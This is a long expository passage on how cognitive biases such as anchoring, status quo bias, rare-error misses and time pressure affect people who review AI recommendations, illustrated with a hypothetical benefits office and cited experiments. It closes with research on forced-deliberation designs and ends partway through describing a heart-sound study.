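The most famous evidence of decline over a long session comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011). The paper covers 1,112 rulings, mostly on parole requests, by eight Israeli judges over 50 days. The judges heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and two food breaks divided the day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a break.

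Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then fall back on the status quo, in this case keeping the prisoner in prison. Refusing a request also took less work. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 for unfavourable ones, and their written verdicts were nearly twice as long.

Critics raised three main objections, which Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, sets out:

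- Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and concluded that the order was not random. The board tried to finish one prison's cases before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, usually went last.
- The effect is implausibly large. The psychologist Daniel Lakens argued that if hunger had such power over the mind, society would fall into "minor chaos every day at 11:45".
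- Judges may manage their time. If they avoid starting a long case just before lunch, and favourable rulings take longer, then the last cases in a session will mostly be refusals even if every ruling is correct.

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, tested the third objection by simulating a judge who never tires or makes errors, but ends a session when the next case would overrun. With five minutes left, 46% of the unfavourable cases would still fit but only 12% of the favourable ones. The simulated decline was similar in size to the real one. To stop in time, the judge needs some hint of how long the next case will take, such as the thickness of the file. Without one, the original study's exclusion of the last 5% of cases could still produce a drop of roughly 15% if successive rulings were also slightly correlated.

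In 2011 the original researchers replied that the decline remained after they accounted for lawyers, but did not report whether it had shrunk. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) gave a fuller answer in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, using new data they collected on 804 rulings from the same parole system. The chance of parole fell from about 60% to about 30% within a session. The decline held when they compared only prisoners with the same legal representation, and they found little sign that judges were aiming for a set session length.

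Two of the four researchers had worked on the 2011 study, so this isn't an independent replication. According to the 2011 study, the order of cases depended mainly on when lawyers arrived, but officials told Meier and colleagues that the prison service had set it at random. It is still reasonable to believe that prisoners heard late in a session did worse in these courts, by perhaps half as much as the famous graph suggests. How much of that difference was due to tiredness is unknown.

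Evidence from other work is mixed. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) found no evidence of decision fatigue in medical judgements at a national telephone advice service. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* describes a study of 605,835 forecasts by financial analysts, whose accuracy fell when they issued many in a day.

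A manager who plots overrides by time of day could easily repeat the parole study's problems. Overrides in the benefits office take longer than acceptances, so if reviewers put off thick files until after lunch, overrides would decline before lunch even if no one was tired. The office also sorts its queue by score, highest first, which puts the claims closest to the line of 70 at the end of the day. If reviewers tire, their judgement will be worst when they reach the most doubtful claims. To test whether they tire, the office would have to shuffle the queue, fix the break times in advance and compare early claims with late ones.

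### Why people miss rare errors

A reviewer can also miss errors because they are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

The effect also occurs among experts at work. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12%.

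People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and demand stronger evidence before they report a find. Stopping sooner is harmful if the evidence is on page nine, but demanding stronger evidence can be sensible. In the earlier calculation, the system was right 95% of the time, and the employer's letter left only a 24% chance that refusing was right. If the system is right 99% of the time, the odds that refusing is right start at 99 to 1, and the same letter reduces them to 99 to 60, or a 62% chance. A reviewer who cared only about the number of errors should now refuse the claim. If she counted a wrong refusal as three times as bad as a wrong payment, she should still pay it, because 3 × 60 is more than 99. Reviewers of a very accurate system therefore need to know how the office weighs the two errors, or they will reasonably let refusals like this one stand.

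A reviewer who checks forty files a day from a system that is right 99% of the time sees one wrong recommendation every two and a half days on average. If the mammogram figures applied to her, she would catch 70% of these errors, compared with 88% in a test where half the recommendations were wrong. These numbers are only a rough guide, because reading a benefits file is a different task from scanning an image. But several of the experiments described earlier gave people advice that was wrong between a quarter and just over half of the time, so they may well overstate how alert reviewers would be in an office.

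Some misses are slips. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their previous answer, which suggests that they had sometimes pressed the usual key out of habit. In later work with more complex images, people still missed many targets even with that option. Letting reviewers reopen a claim before the letter goes out would take little effort and would help them correct slips.

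### Thirty seconds to answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested whether people rely more on AI when they have to hurry. This was part of their work on "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Participants worked on seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to answer some puzzles correctly and give confident wrong answers to others.

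The first experiment had 359 participants. People without the chatbot got 46% of the puzzles right. Those who could use it got 71% right when it was set to be accurate and 32% when it was set to be wrong. People who consulted it followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence by about 12 percentage points, although roughly half its answers were wrong.

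The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest as long as they liked.

| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Correct with the chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |

The last two rows cover only puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot. The time limit made people less accurate but not noticeably more likely to follow wrong advice, which they did about three quarters of the time even without a limit. The fall in the last row may partly reflect people running out of time, since the researchers counted unanswered puzzles as wrong. Giving reviewers in an office more time would therefore probably improve their decisions but would not, by itself, stop them from deferring.

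In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20% in the comparison group, and also followed slightly more of the right ones. The experiment combined money and feedback, so it can't show which helped.

Shaw told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, that the puzzles show the effect clearly but don't fully represent how people use AI. One difference from the benefits office is that participants chose whether to open the chatbot, while the reviewer has no choice about seeing "refuse, 84".

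### Changing the queue

Shuffling the queue is the easiest change, and it stops the most doubtful claims from always arriving last. One case can still influence the next, as it did for the Indian loan officers, who judged files in random order, but the harm doesn't fall on the same group of claimants every day. Separating similar claims may reduce this influence more, because the effect was much stronger between asylum applicants of the same nationality. However, reviewers then lose the speed that comes from handling similar claims together.

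Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley (2022), in *AI-Moderated Decision-Making*, had software choose the next case. One model estimated how much a person's recent decisions were influencing their judgement, and another picked the case that should reduce that influence. They tested this on 90 online workers who read product reviews and said whether they were interested in the product. Compared with random order, the learned order raised agreement with the correct answer by about 7%, and alternating strong and weak cases raised it by 3%.

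This is an early result, and both of its measures are weak. The "correct" answer was the rating given by whoever wrote the review, but a person can reasonably have no interest in a book that someone else loved. Echterhoff and colleagues measured bias by the correlation between a decision and the number of cases since the last positive one. But a strict reviewer has long runs of rejections and is also likely to reject the next case, so some correlation would appear even if earlier cases had no influence. The method needs a test with professional reviewers and cases whose right answers are known. In the benefits office it would have another problem, because the software that decides which claims are strong would make the same mistakes as the software under review.

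Limits on volume have a firmer basis, and an office can calculate them from how long its files take to review. Forty claims in a seven-hour day leave ten and a half minutes for each. If reading a file to the end and writing up the decision takes twenty minutes, a reviewer can handle 21 a day, and she could meet a higher target only by skipping pages. In the loan experiment, officers who spent longer on a file were also less influenced by the one before it. Breaks are easy to provide and worth having for other reasons, but the evidence that they improve decisions is weaker, because time management could also explain the parole judges' apparent recovery after eating.

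The most far-reaching change is to send reviewers only the doubtful claims. Errors are then more common among the claims they see, and they have more time for each one. If the software recommends 10,000 refusals, of which 100 are wrong, and the office can pick out 2,000 doubtful ones that contain 60 of the errors, the error rate among the claims reviewed rises from 1% to 3%.

| Arrangement | Wrong refusals caught | Wrong payments added | Errors left |
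|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Review all 10,000 (catch rate 40%, false override rate 3%) | 40 | 297 | 357 |
| Review the doubtful 2,000 at the same rates | 24 | 58 | 134 |
| Review the doubtful 2,000 with more time (70% and 1%) | 42 | 19 | 77 |

Only the last arrangement leaves fewer errors than no review at all. Its rates are assumptions about what reviewers would achieve with five times as much time per file, so an office would have to measure them. The office would also send out 8,000 refusals that nobody had checked, including 40 wrong ones, and would need a legal basis for fully automating those decisions.

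Much then depends on how the office picks the doubtful claims. Picking them by score alone would have missed the woman whose shifts were cut, because her score of 84 is well above the line of 70 and does not reflect the age of the employer's records. The office would do better to look for signs that the software's information might be out of date, such as a recent change in working hours or a letter from an employer, and to add a random sample of the remaining claims to catch problems nobody has thought of.

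## What happens when several biases act together

The woman whose shifts were cut will get her housing support only if the reviewer reads the file properly, notices the letter that contradicts the software, concludes that the refusal is wrong and then overrides it. The biases described so far act at different steps, and if the reviewer fails at any step, the refusal goes out.

### Four steps to catching an error

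Each step has a probability, which counts only the wrong recommendations that got through the step before:

- *Looking* is how often the reviewer reads the pages that would reveal the error.
- *Noticing* is how often, having read them, she sees that something there contradicts the recommendation.
- *Judging* is how often, having noticed the contradiction, she concludes that the recommendation is wrong.
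- *Overriding* is how often, having reached that conclusion, she changes the decision.

Multiplying the four probabilities gives the catch rate. This holds even when the steps influence each other, because each probability is conditional on the earlier steps.

Suppose the probabilities in the benefits office are 0.8, 0.7, 0.75 and 0.8. These are invented figures, chosen so that no step looks alarming. The catch rate is then

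0.8 × 0.7 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.336.

The table follows the 500 wrong refusals from the earlier example through the four steps.

| Step | Probability | Cases that pass | Cases lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking | 0.80 | 400 | 100 |
| Noticing | 0.70 | 280 | 120 |
| Judging | 0.75 | 210 | 70 |
| Overriding | 0.80 | 168 | 42 |

A manager who studied only one of these steps would see reviewers succeed at least 70% of the time, but across all the steps they miss two thirds of the wrong refusals. If they also override 2% of the 9,500 right refusals, they add 190 errors, more than they correct, and the total rises from 500 to 522. Under the break-even rule, they would need to catch 38% of the wrong refusals. The review could still be worth having if a wrong refusal is at least 1.13 times as bad as a wrong payment.

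Improving a single step helps less than one might hope:

| Change | Catch rate | Wrong refusals caught | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.336 | 168 | 522 |
| Perfect overriding | 0.420 | 210 | 480 |
| Perfect noticing | 0.480 | 240 | 450 |
| All four steps at 0.9 | 0.656 | 328 | 362 |

An office that removed its override form and all fear of blame might make the last step perfect, but it would still miss 58% of the wrong refusals. Making the noticing step perfect instead would catch more, because that step is the weakest. It would still catch only 72 of the 120 cases lost there, since the rest would fail at later steps. Raising all four steps to 0.9 would nearly double the original catch rate.

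The model leaves out several things that matter in practice. For example, it holds the false override rate at 2%, although making overriding easier will probably raise that rate too. With perfect overriding, a false override rate of just over 2.2% would cancel the benefit of review over no review.

The model also assumes that changing one probability leaves the others the same. Suppose the office makes every reviewer open page nine. The reviewers who used to skip it may be the most hurried, and they might notice the contradiction only 30% of the time. The average chance of noticing it would then be 62% instead of 70%, and the catch rate would rise to 0.372 instead of the 0.42 that the model predicts.

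Finally, a reviewer can skip the first three steps and still be right by luck, like the one who overrides every twentieth case.

### How one bias can strengthen another

A reviewer who anchors on the 84 may then look for grounds to refuse, which is confirmation bias. Finding some makes her more confident, so an override note seems less worth her time and she is more likely to leave the pre-filled "refuse" in place.

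A chain like this weakens several steps at once. If the anchor lowers each of the four probabilities by a tenth of its value, the catch rate falls from 0.336 to 0.220. The office then catches 110 wrong refusals instead of 168, about a third fewer, even though the bias looks small when measured at any single step.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the link between confidence and reliance. In the experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates in front of them. Experts who felt more confident while working with the AI relied on it more, but those who had felt more confident when working alone relied on it less.

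This finding fits the chain but doesn't establish it. Agreeing with the AI may have made the experts confident, or a third factor, such as an easy image, may have produced both the agreement and the confidence. Which explanation is right matters to an office that asks reviewers how sure they are and rechecks only the cases they are unsure about. If relying on the software makes reviewers confident, the office will skip the cases in which reviewers accepted the software's errors.

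Time pressure led the experts to give more weight to the AI's estimate. They did not abandon correct answers for the AI's wrong ones more often, but when they did abandon one, they ended up further from the truth. An office that counted only wrong decisions would have concluded that hurrying did no harm. That may be true for a yes-or-no refusal but false for a decision about how much to pay.

### When biases pull in opposite directions

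Biases can also offset each other. A reviewer who distrusts software will resist its recommendation, and one who has already formed a view of the claim may keep that view when the recommendation disagrees. Keeping a first view helps only when it is right. In the pathology experiment, the experts' first estimates influenced their final answers slightly more than the AI's estimates did, but about 7% of the time a wrong AI estimate still overturned a correct first answer.

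A person can distrust an AI and still be influenced by it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 46 people in Britain decided whether fictitious patients had a common cold, influenza or dengue fever. They answered once on their own and again after seeing an AI's diagnosis. Each participant used two AI systems, one trained on equal numbers of all three diseases and the other mostly on dengue. The researchers chose the cases so that each system was right exactly half the time.

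| | Balanced system | System trained mostly on dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right | 55% | 12% |
| Kept their answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 58% | 75% |

When the system was skewed toward dengue, participants rejected more of its bad advice but also nearly all of its good advice. The researchers think participants noticed the skew and stopped following the system's advice, which is an example of algorithm aversion.

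But advice from the skewed system still shifted participants' answers towards dengue. Over the 60 patients, participants also became more likely to choose dengue in their *first* answers, before they saw any advice about that patient. A reviewer who often complains about the software may likewise be learning from it what an ineligible claim looks like.

Von Felten and colleagues interpret the drift as the system's bias and the participants' base rate neglect (giving too little weight to how common each disease is) reinforcing each other. The experiment doesn't fully support this interpretation because it varied the system's bias but not the participants', so it is unknown whether people without base rate neglect would have drifted just as far. The analyses of this part were also exploratory, because the researchers changed their methods after registering the plan.

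Offsetting biases are a poor substitute for having none. Two biases can cancel out on average and still leave individual cases wrong, because a reviewer's distrust of the software isn't limited to the files where it has made a mistake. Suppose this distrust raises the office's catch rate from 33.6% to 50% but also raises the false override rate from 2% to 5%. The reviewers now rescue 250 claims, but they miss another 250 and add 475 wrong payments, for a total of 725 errors.

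### A face-matching experiment with two biases

In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) studied the effects of both a machine's score and irrelevant background information. They recruited 149 American adults online to act as facial examiners and compare a surveillance image of a robber with three candidates that facial recognition software had supposedly found. None of the candidates was the robber, so the only correct answer was "none of them".

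Each participant did the task twice, with different faces. In one round, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, they randomly described one candidate as someone who had committed similar crimes, one as someone who was in prison at the time of the robbery and one as someone who had served in the military. Participants rated each candidate's similarity to the robber from 1 to 7, then picked one candidate as the culprit or picked nobody.

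| Information attached to the candidate | Average similarity rating | Share of those who picked someone |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Similar past crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Military service | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The scores changed how similar the faces looked to people, but not whom they picked. A criminal record had a large effect on whom they picked, while the overall effect of background information on similarity ratings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058).

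We can't conclude from this study that a story about a person is more dangerous than a number from a machine, because all the faces in the score task were White and all those in the background task were Black. Most participants were White, and people find faces of another race harder to tell apart, which could have left more room for bias in the background task. The evidence that choices were unaffected is also weak. Only 110 people picked someone in the score task, so the true share who would pick the top-scored candidate could plausibly be as high as 43%.

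Inattention was another problem. At the end, participants were asked which of six statements about the candidates were true, and only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes. The researchers had planned to exclude the rest but kept everybody. They argue that inattentive participants tend to weaken an effect, so the true effects may be larger. The referees of Stewart and Kukucka's paper also raised inattention in their published reports, along with participants' lack of training and the single attempt at each task, which gave participants no chance to learn how reliable the scores were.

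The main limitation on combined effects is that no candidate had both a score and a criminal record, so the two biases were never tested together. Pairing every score with every kind of background, on the same faces, would show whether a score of 98 harms a candidate more when that candidate has a record.

In real systems, one feature of the screen often triggers several biases at once. Stewart and Kukucka describe a 2012 study in which Itiel Dror and colleagues shuffled the lists of possible matches that a fingerprint database produces. Examiners spent longer on whichever print came first and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was. They saw that print first and, as far as they knew, the computer had ranked it the best match, so the study can't separate an order effect from automation bias. The benefits office's queue also puts the highest score first.

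### Bias that travels with the file

The biases described so far act on one reviewer, but a case usually passes through several people. In *Biased and Biasing*, the psychologist Dror (2025) describes two ways bias can pass between them, using examples from criminal justice. In a bias cascade, the same biasing information reaches several stages, as when a DNA examiner and a fingerprint examiner both hear that an eyewitness has identified the suspect. In a bias snowball, each stage also adds to the biasing information. The fingerprint examiner hears about both the eyewitness's identification and the DNA result, which the identification has already influenced.

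When several judgments rest on the same evidence, a reviewer can count that evidence more than once. For example, a benefits investigator might read a claimant's automated score of 84 before calling her employer, then write "probable undeclared income" in the file. The reviewer then sees both the score and the investigator's opinion. If the claimant appeals, the appeals officer sees the score, the opinion and a refusal, all of which trace back to employer records that were two months out of date.

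The odds calculation used earlier shows how quickly biases compound. Suppose the odds that the claim is ineligible start at even, and the income mismatch raises them to 4 to 1, an 80% chance. In a cascade, the investigator, the reviewer and the appeals officer each treat the mismatch as new evidence and add it to the conclusion they inherited. The odds become 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a 98% chance. In a snowball, each of the three adds a separate exaggeration. If each exaggeration doubles the odds, a claim whose true odds are even ends at 8 to 1, which looks like an 89% chance of ineligibility.

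Cuellar, Mauro and Luby (2022) formally modeled this for forensic evidence in *A Probabilistic Formalisation Of Contextual Bias*, using the same form of Bayes' rule. In their simulations, even minor biases at an early stage could become large by the time a court decides on guilt. They used simulations because nobody had run experiments on the whole chain.

Dror's account explains why adding checks can catch fewer errors than expected. Engineers often picture a series of safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, where an error that slips through one slice will hit the next as long as the holes are in different places. When each person reads the previous person's conclusion first, the holes start to line up, so the same error is more likely to get past everyone. In April 2024 an Oregon court refused to let prosecutors say that a second firearms examiner had verified the first one's conclusions,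 because the second had known those conclusions beforehand.

Experiments have found evidence for single links in the chain. In a 2006 study by Dror and David Charlton, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. It is much less certain whether bias grows from link to link in practice. Dror's paper contains no new data on this, and *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) notes that most research on people and AI covers a single decision or a single AI agent. Some links may also have the opposite effect. For example, an appeals officer who has seen many bad refusals from the same software may give the score less weight than it deserves.

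Reviewers' errors can feed back into the software. If the office retrains its system on its own past decisions, every wrong refusal that a reviewer accepted becomes an example of a correct one. The next version will then show reviewers a higher confidence score for claimants whose employers have just cut their shifts. *Evaluating bias in forensic evidence* similarly applies Dror's account to AI tools, describing how bias enters through the training data and then spreads through the same institutional habits as human bias.

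### What experiments on combinations can show

Researchers have long known about this gap. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017) quotes a complaint that psychologists have studied most biases "in complete isolation". *How Do HCI Researchers Study Cognitive Biases?* (Boonprakong, Tag and colleagues, 2025) reviewed computing research and found 127 papers on cognitive biases published between 2010 and May 2024, of which only 26 were about people working with AI.

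Experiments that separately vary two or more of the five biases in a review of AI output are even rarer. The pathology study measured both anchoring and automation bias, but it varied only the presence of the AI and the time limit. Both measures also depend on how far people moved towards the AI's answer, so they partly measure the same thing. The greenhouse gas experiment by Beck and colleagues comes closer because it varied both effort and the AI's early record, but only effort made a difference, so there was little combined effect to study. None of these studies varied sunk cost.

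A proper test would be a factorial experiment, in which researchers switch each bias on and off independently. For anchoring and status quo bias, they would need four groups of reviewers with the same files. The catch rates might look like this, again with invented numbers:

| | Blank decision box | Box already says "refuse" |
|---|---|---|
| Score hidden | 60% | 45% |
| Score shown | 40% | ? |

Showing the score lowers the catch rate from 60% to 40%, a cut of one third, and filling in the box lowers it from 60% to 45%, a cut of one quarter. If the two biases act at different steps and don't influence each other, the missing figure, the catch rate with both present, should be 60% × 2/3 × 3/4, or 30%. Subtracting both drops from 60% gives 25%, which is too low because the second bias can only reduce the catches that remain after the first. A result well below 30% would mean that the biases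 strengthen each other, and one well above it would mean that they overlap or offset. A researcher who expected 25% and found 30% could wrongly conclude that the biases partly cancel.

Such experiments also have to be large. With four equal groups, measuring how much one bias changes the effect of another takes about four times as many people as measuring an average effect of the same size. Testing every combination of the five biases, with each switched on or off, would require 32 groups. This helps explain why researchers have mostly studied one bias at a time, and why a small study that finds no interaction is only weak evidence that none exists.

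The evidence therefore doesn't show whether the five biases together are worse than their separate effects would suggest. An office can't estimate the combined damage by adding up losses from studies of radiologists, bail judges and online workers, because these groups did different tasks and made different kinds of error.

In the four-step model, the catch rate can't be higher than the probability of the weakest step, apart from lucky guesses. This limit holds however the biases interact. If reviewers override only half of the recommendations they believe are wrong, the office will catch at most half of its errors, whatever it does about anchoring.

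## Making reviewers think before they accept

If reviewers accept recommendations too easily, a designer can add a step that makes them think first. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt doctors before they settle on the first plausible answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites medical studies in which these interruptions improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias did.

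The evidence on AI advice is weaker. Making people deliberate often helps them reject wrong recommendations, but it can also make them reject right ones. In a recent trial with doctors and medical students, answering before seeing the AI's answer did not help.

### Seven forms of forced deliberation

The benefits office could add any of these steps to its screen:

| Step | What it would look like in the office | Main target |
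|---|---|---|
| Answering first | The reviewer reads the file and records "refuse" or "pay" before she sees the score | Anchoring |
| Delay | The score appears only after 30 seconds with the file | Anchoring |
| Advice on request | The score stays hidden until she clicks to see it | Anchoring, and resistance to unwanted advice |
| Written reason | She has to explain an acceptance as well as an override | Status quo bias |
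| Arguments for both sides | The screen gives the best case for refusing and the best case for paying | Confirmation bias |
| Partial explanation | The system points out the income mismatch but leaves her to work out what it means | Accepting without checking |
| Reliability prompt | A coloured light shows how far to trust the recommendation on this claim | Trusting every recommendation equally |

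Earlier research supported some of these designs. Buçinca and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people made better decisions when they decided on their own before seeing the AI's advice. They also cite evidence that people resist unrequested advice when it contradicts their first idea, which is a reason to show advice only when they ask for it.

None of the steps does much about sunk cost or the order of the queue. De Brito Duarte and Campos also warn, in *Looking For Cognitive Bias In AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, that a step that weakens one bias can strengthen another. A reviewer who has already typed "pay" can anchor on her own answer. If she has to write a reason for accepting a refusal, she will search the file for grounds to refuse, as confirmation bias would have led her to do anyway.

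Giving reviewers more control over the software can also backfire. Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023), in *If I Had All the Time in the World*, describe research in which people who believed they had customised a recommendation system were more likely to follow its advice, accurate or not.

### The meal experiment

Most research on forced deliberation with AI builds on an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, who showed 199 American online workers pictures of meals. For each meal, participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements. For a quarter of the meals, it left out the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

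The researchers tested three ways of forcing people to deliberate. Some participants had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, some made their own choice first and could then revise it, and some waited 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. Of the remaining participants, some saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, and some worked without AI.

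| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forced deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Making people deliberate reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%, and the three ways of doing this did not differ significantly. But when the AI was wrong, people who never saw its suggestion still did much better than those who were made to deliberate about it.

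Overall accuracy barely changed. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that forced deliberation also reduced reliance on the AI's correct suggestions. The table allows a rough estimate of the resulting loss in accuracy. If accuracy rose from 8% to 27% on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, but only from 56% to 57% overall, it must have fallen from about 72% to about 67% on the other meals.

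That trade is harmless when a quarter of the suggestions are wrong, but in the benefits office only 5% are. The same changes would improve accuracy by 19 points on 5% of the files and reduce it by 5 points on the other 95%, so almost four more decisions in every hundred would be wrong. The 5-point loss is only an estimate from rounded averages, and choosing an ingredient isn't much like judging a claim. But a fall in overreliance doesn't prove that an office's decisions have improved.

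Participants found the forced designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. If an office let its reviewers choose between two designs, they might therefore choose the less effective one.

Buçinca and colleagues also measured participants' need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Among people who scored above the median, forced deliberation reduced overreliance from 77% to 57%. Among the others, overreliance fell from 50% to 37%, a change that was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that forced deliberation mostly helps people who already like to think hard. That may be right, but they analysed the two groups separately, and both became much better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. The people who enjoyed thinking were also the ones who liked the forced designs less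 than the ordinary ones.

### Giving reviewers something specific to think about

A pause gives a reviewer time but no guidance on how to use it. Later researchers tried steps that direct people's attention to the AI's reasoning, the opposite answer or the chance that the AI is wrong.

In 2025, Sander de Jong and colleagues tested partial explanations in two experiments, with 264 and 210 participants. They reasoned that people who had to complete the AI's reasoning themselves would notice if it was faulty. According to a summary in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), people who saw part of the AI's solution followed its wrong answers less than people who saw no explanation, but people who saw the complete solution followed them least.

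This makes sense if people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* proposes. Across its five studies, with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. So if the benefits office shows its reviewer the two conflicting income figures, it should put the month next to each so that she can see at once when one is out of date.

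Forced deliberation did worse in a setting closer to real casework. In 2025, Vejandla, Ray and colleagues studied 373 people who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases with biased AI recommendations. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of that bias. The failure was clearest among people with a low need for cognition, which fits the worry that these steps do least for the reviewers who most need them.

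In the first of their two studies, Recchia and colleagues tested showing people arguments for both sides. Each of 192 participants answered four hard questions, each with two possible answers, and recorded how confident they were. They then questioned a language model before answering again. The model's own answer was right for three of the four questions. Half of the participants also read the model's best argument for each possible answer before the conversation.

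Participants who had read the arguments deferred less to the model. On average, the conversation roughly tripled the odds they gave the model's answer, compared with about a fivefold increase for the others. Those who had read the arguments were also more accurate when the model was wrong, but their confidence matched their accuracy less well. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model alone, but the researchers found no significant overall benefit from the arguments. Because everyone had answered first, the study can't show whether that step helped.

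The transcripts suggest why some people corrected the model. In 72 conversations, the participant ended up right although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants noticed contradictions in the model's responses, used the responses to work out the answer, or did both. A reviewer who is given a numerical score, such as 84, can't question it in this way.

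Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of prompt for people reviewing AI-written plans. Each of the 214 participants judged a plan and a draft for each of five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted flaw. One group had to name an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

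People who named an assumption accepted flawed work less often than people who answered the what-if question, so Ghosh and colleagues recommend prompts about assumptions. But neither prompt differed significantly from clicking "Proceed", so the experiment provides little evidence that either one helped. Doing both was no better. Participants found the what-if question more helpful.

When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, the order of the four groups reversed, and the assumptions group became the least accurate. The difference between tasks with and without flaws also reversed. A coding mistake would explain both reversals, but until someone checks for one, a designer shouldn't rely on this experiment to choose a prompt.

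Making people respond may even be unnecessary. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' own experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot designed to steer their choices. A separate program warned some of them when this was happening. Without warnings, people followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. With a warning at the right moment, they followed 53.7%. When the warning also required a written response, they followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other figures. With about 30 people in each group, the results don't establish that the written response did harm, but they also give no reason to assume that more effort means more protection. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles that language models play in decisions, also notes that doctors who get too many interruptions develop alert fatigue and stop paying attention to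 them.

The best result with doctors comes from showing them how reliable the AI is likely to be. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating averaged scores from three other language models from different families.

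Physicians who saw the prompts scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the same group's earlier trial, flawed advice had lowered the scores of doctors trained in AI by about 14 points. The prompts may therefore have offset a substantial part of that drop, though the two trials used different doctors and a different version of ChatGPT.

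These physicians may not have thought harder. The traffic light gave them new information about which answers were suspect, and they could have used it without any extra thought. That is fine if the light is accurate. In the benefits office, though, three other models would probably have to rely on the same outdated employer records, in which case the light would be green for the woman whose shifts were cut.

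### Forty heart sounds and a failing system

Schlicker and colleagues tested answering first on an important problem for human review, a good system that stops working. Their 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with help from what they believed was an AI. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that its accuracy fell from 90% on the first ten sounds to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and zero on the last ten.

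Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The others listened first, gave an answer and said how confident they were in it, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Everyone could replay the recording as often as they liked. The researchers expected that people who answered first would be better at detecting and overriding the system's errors.

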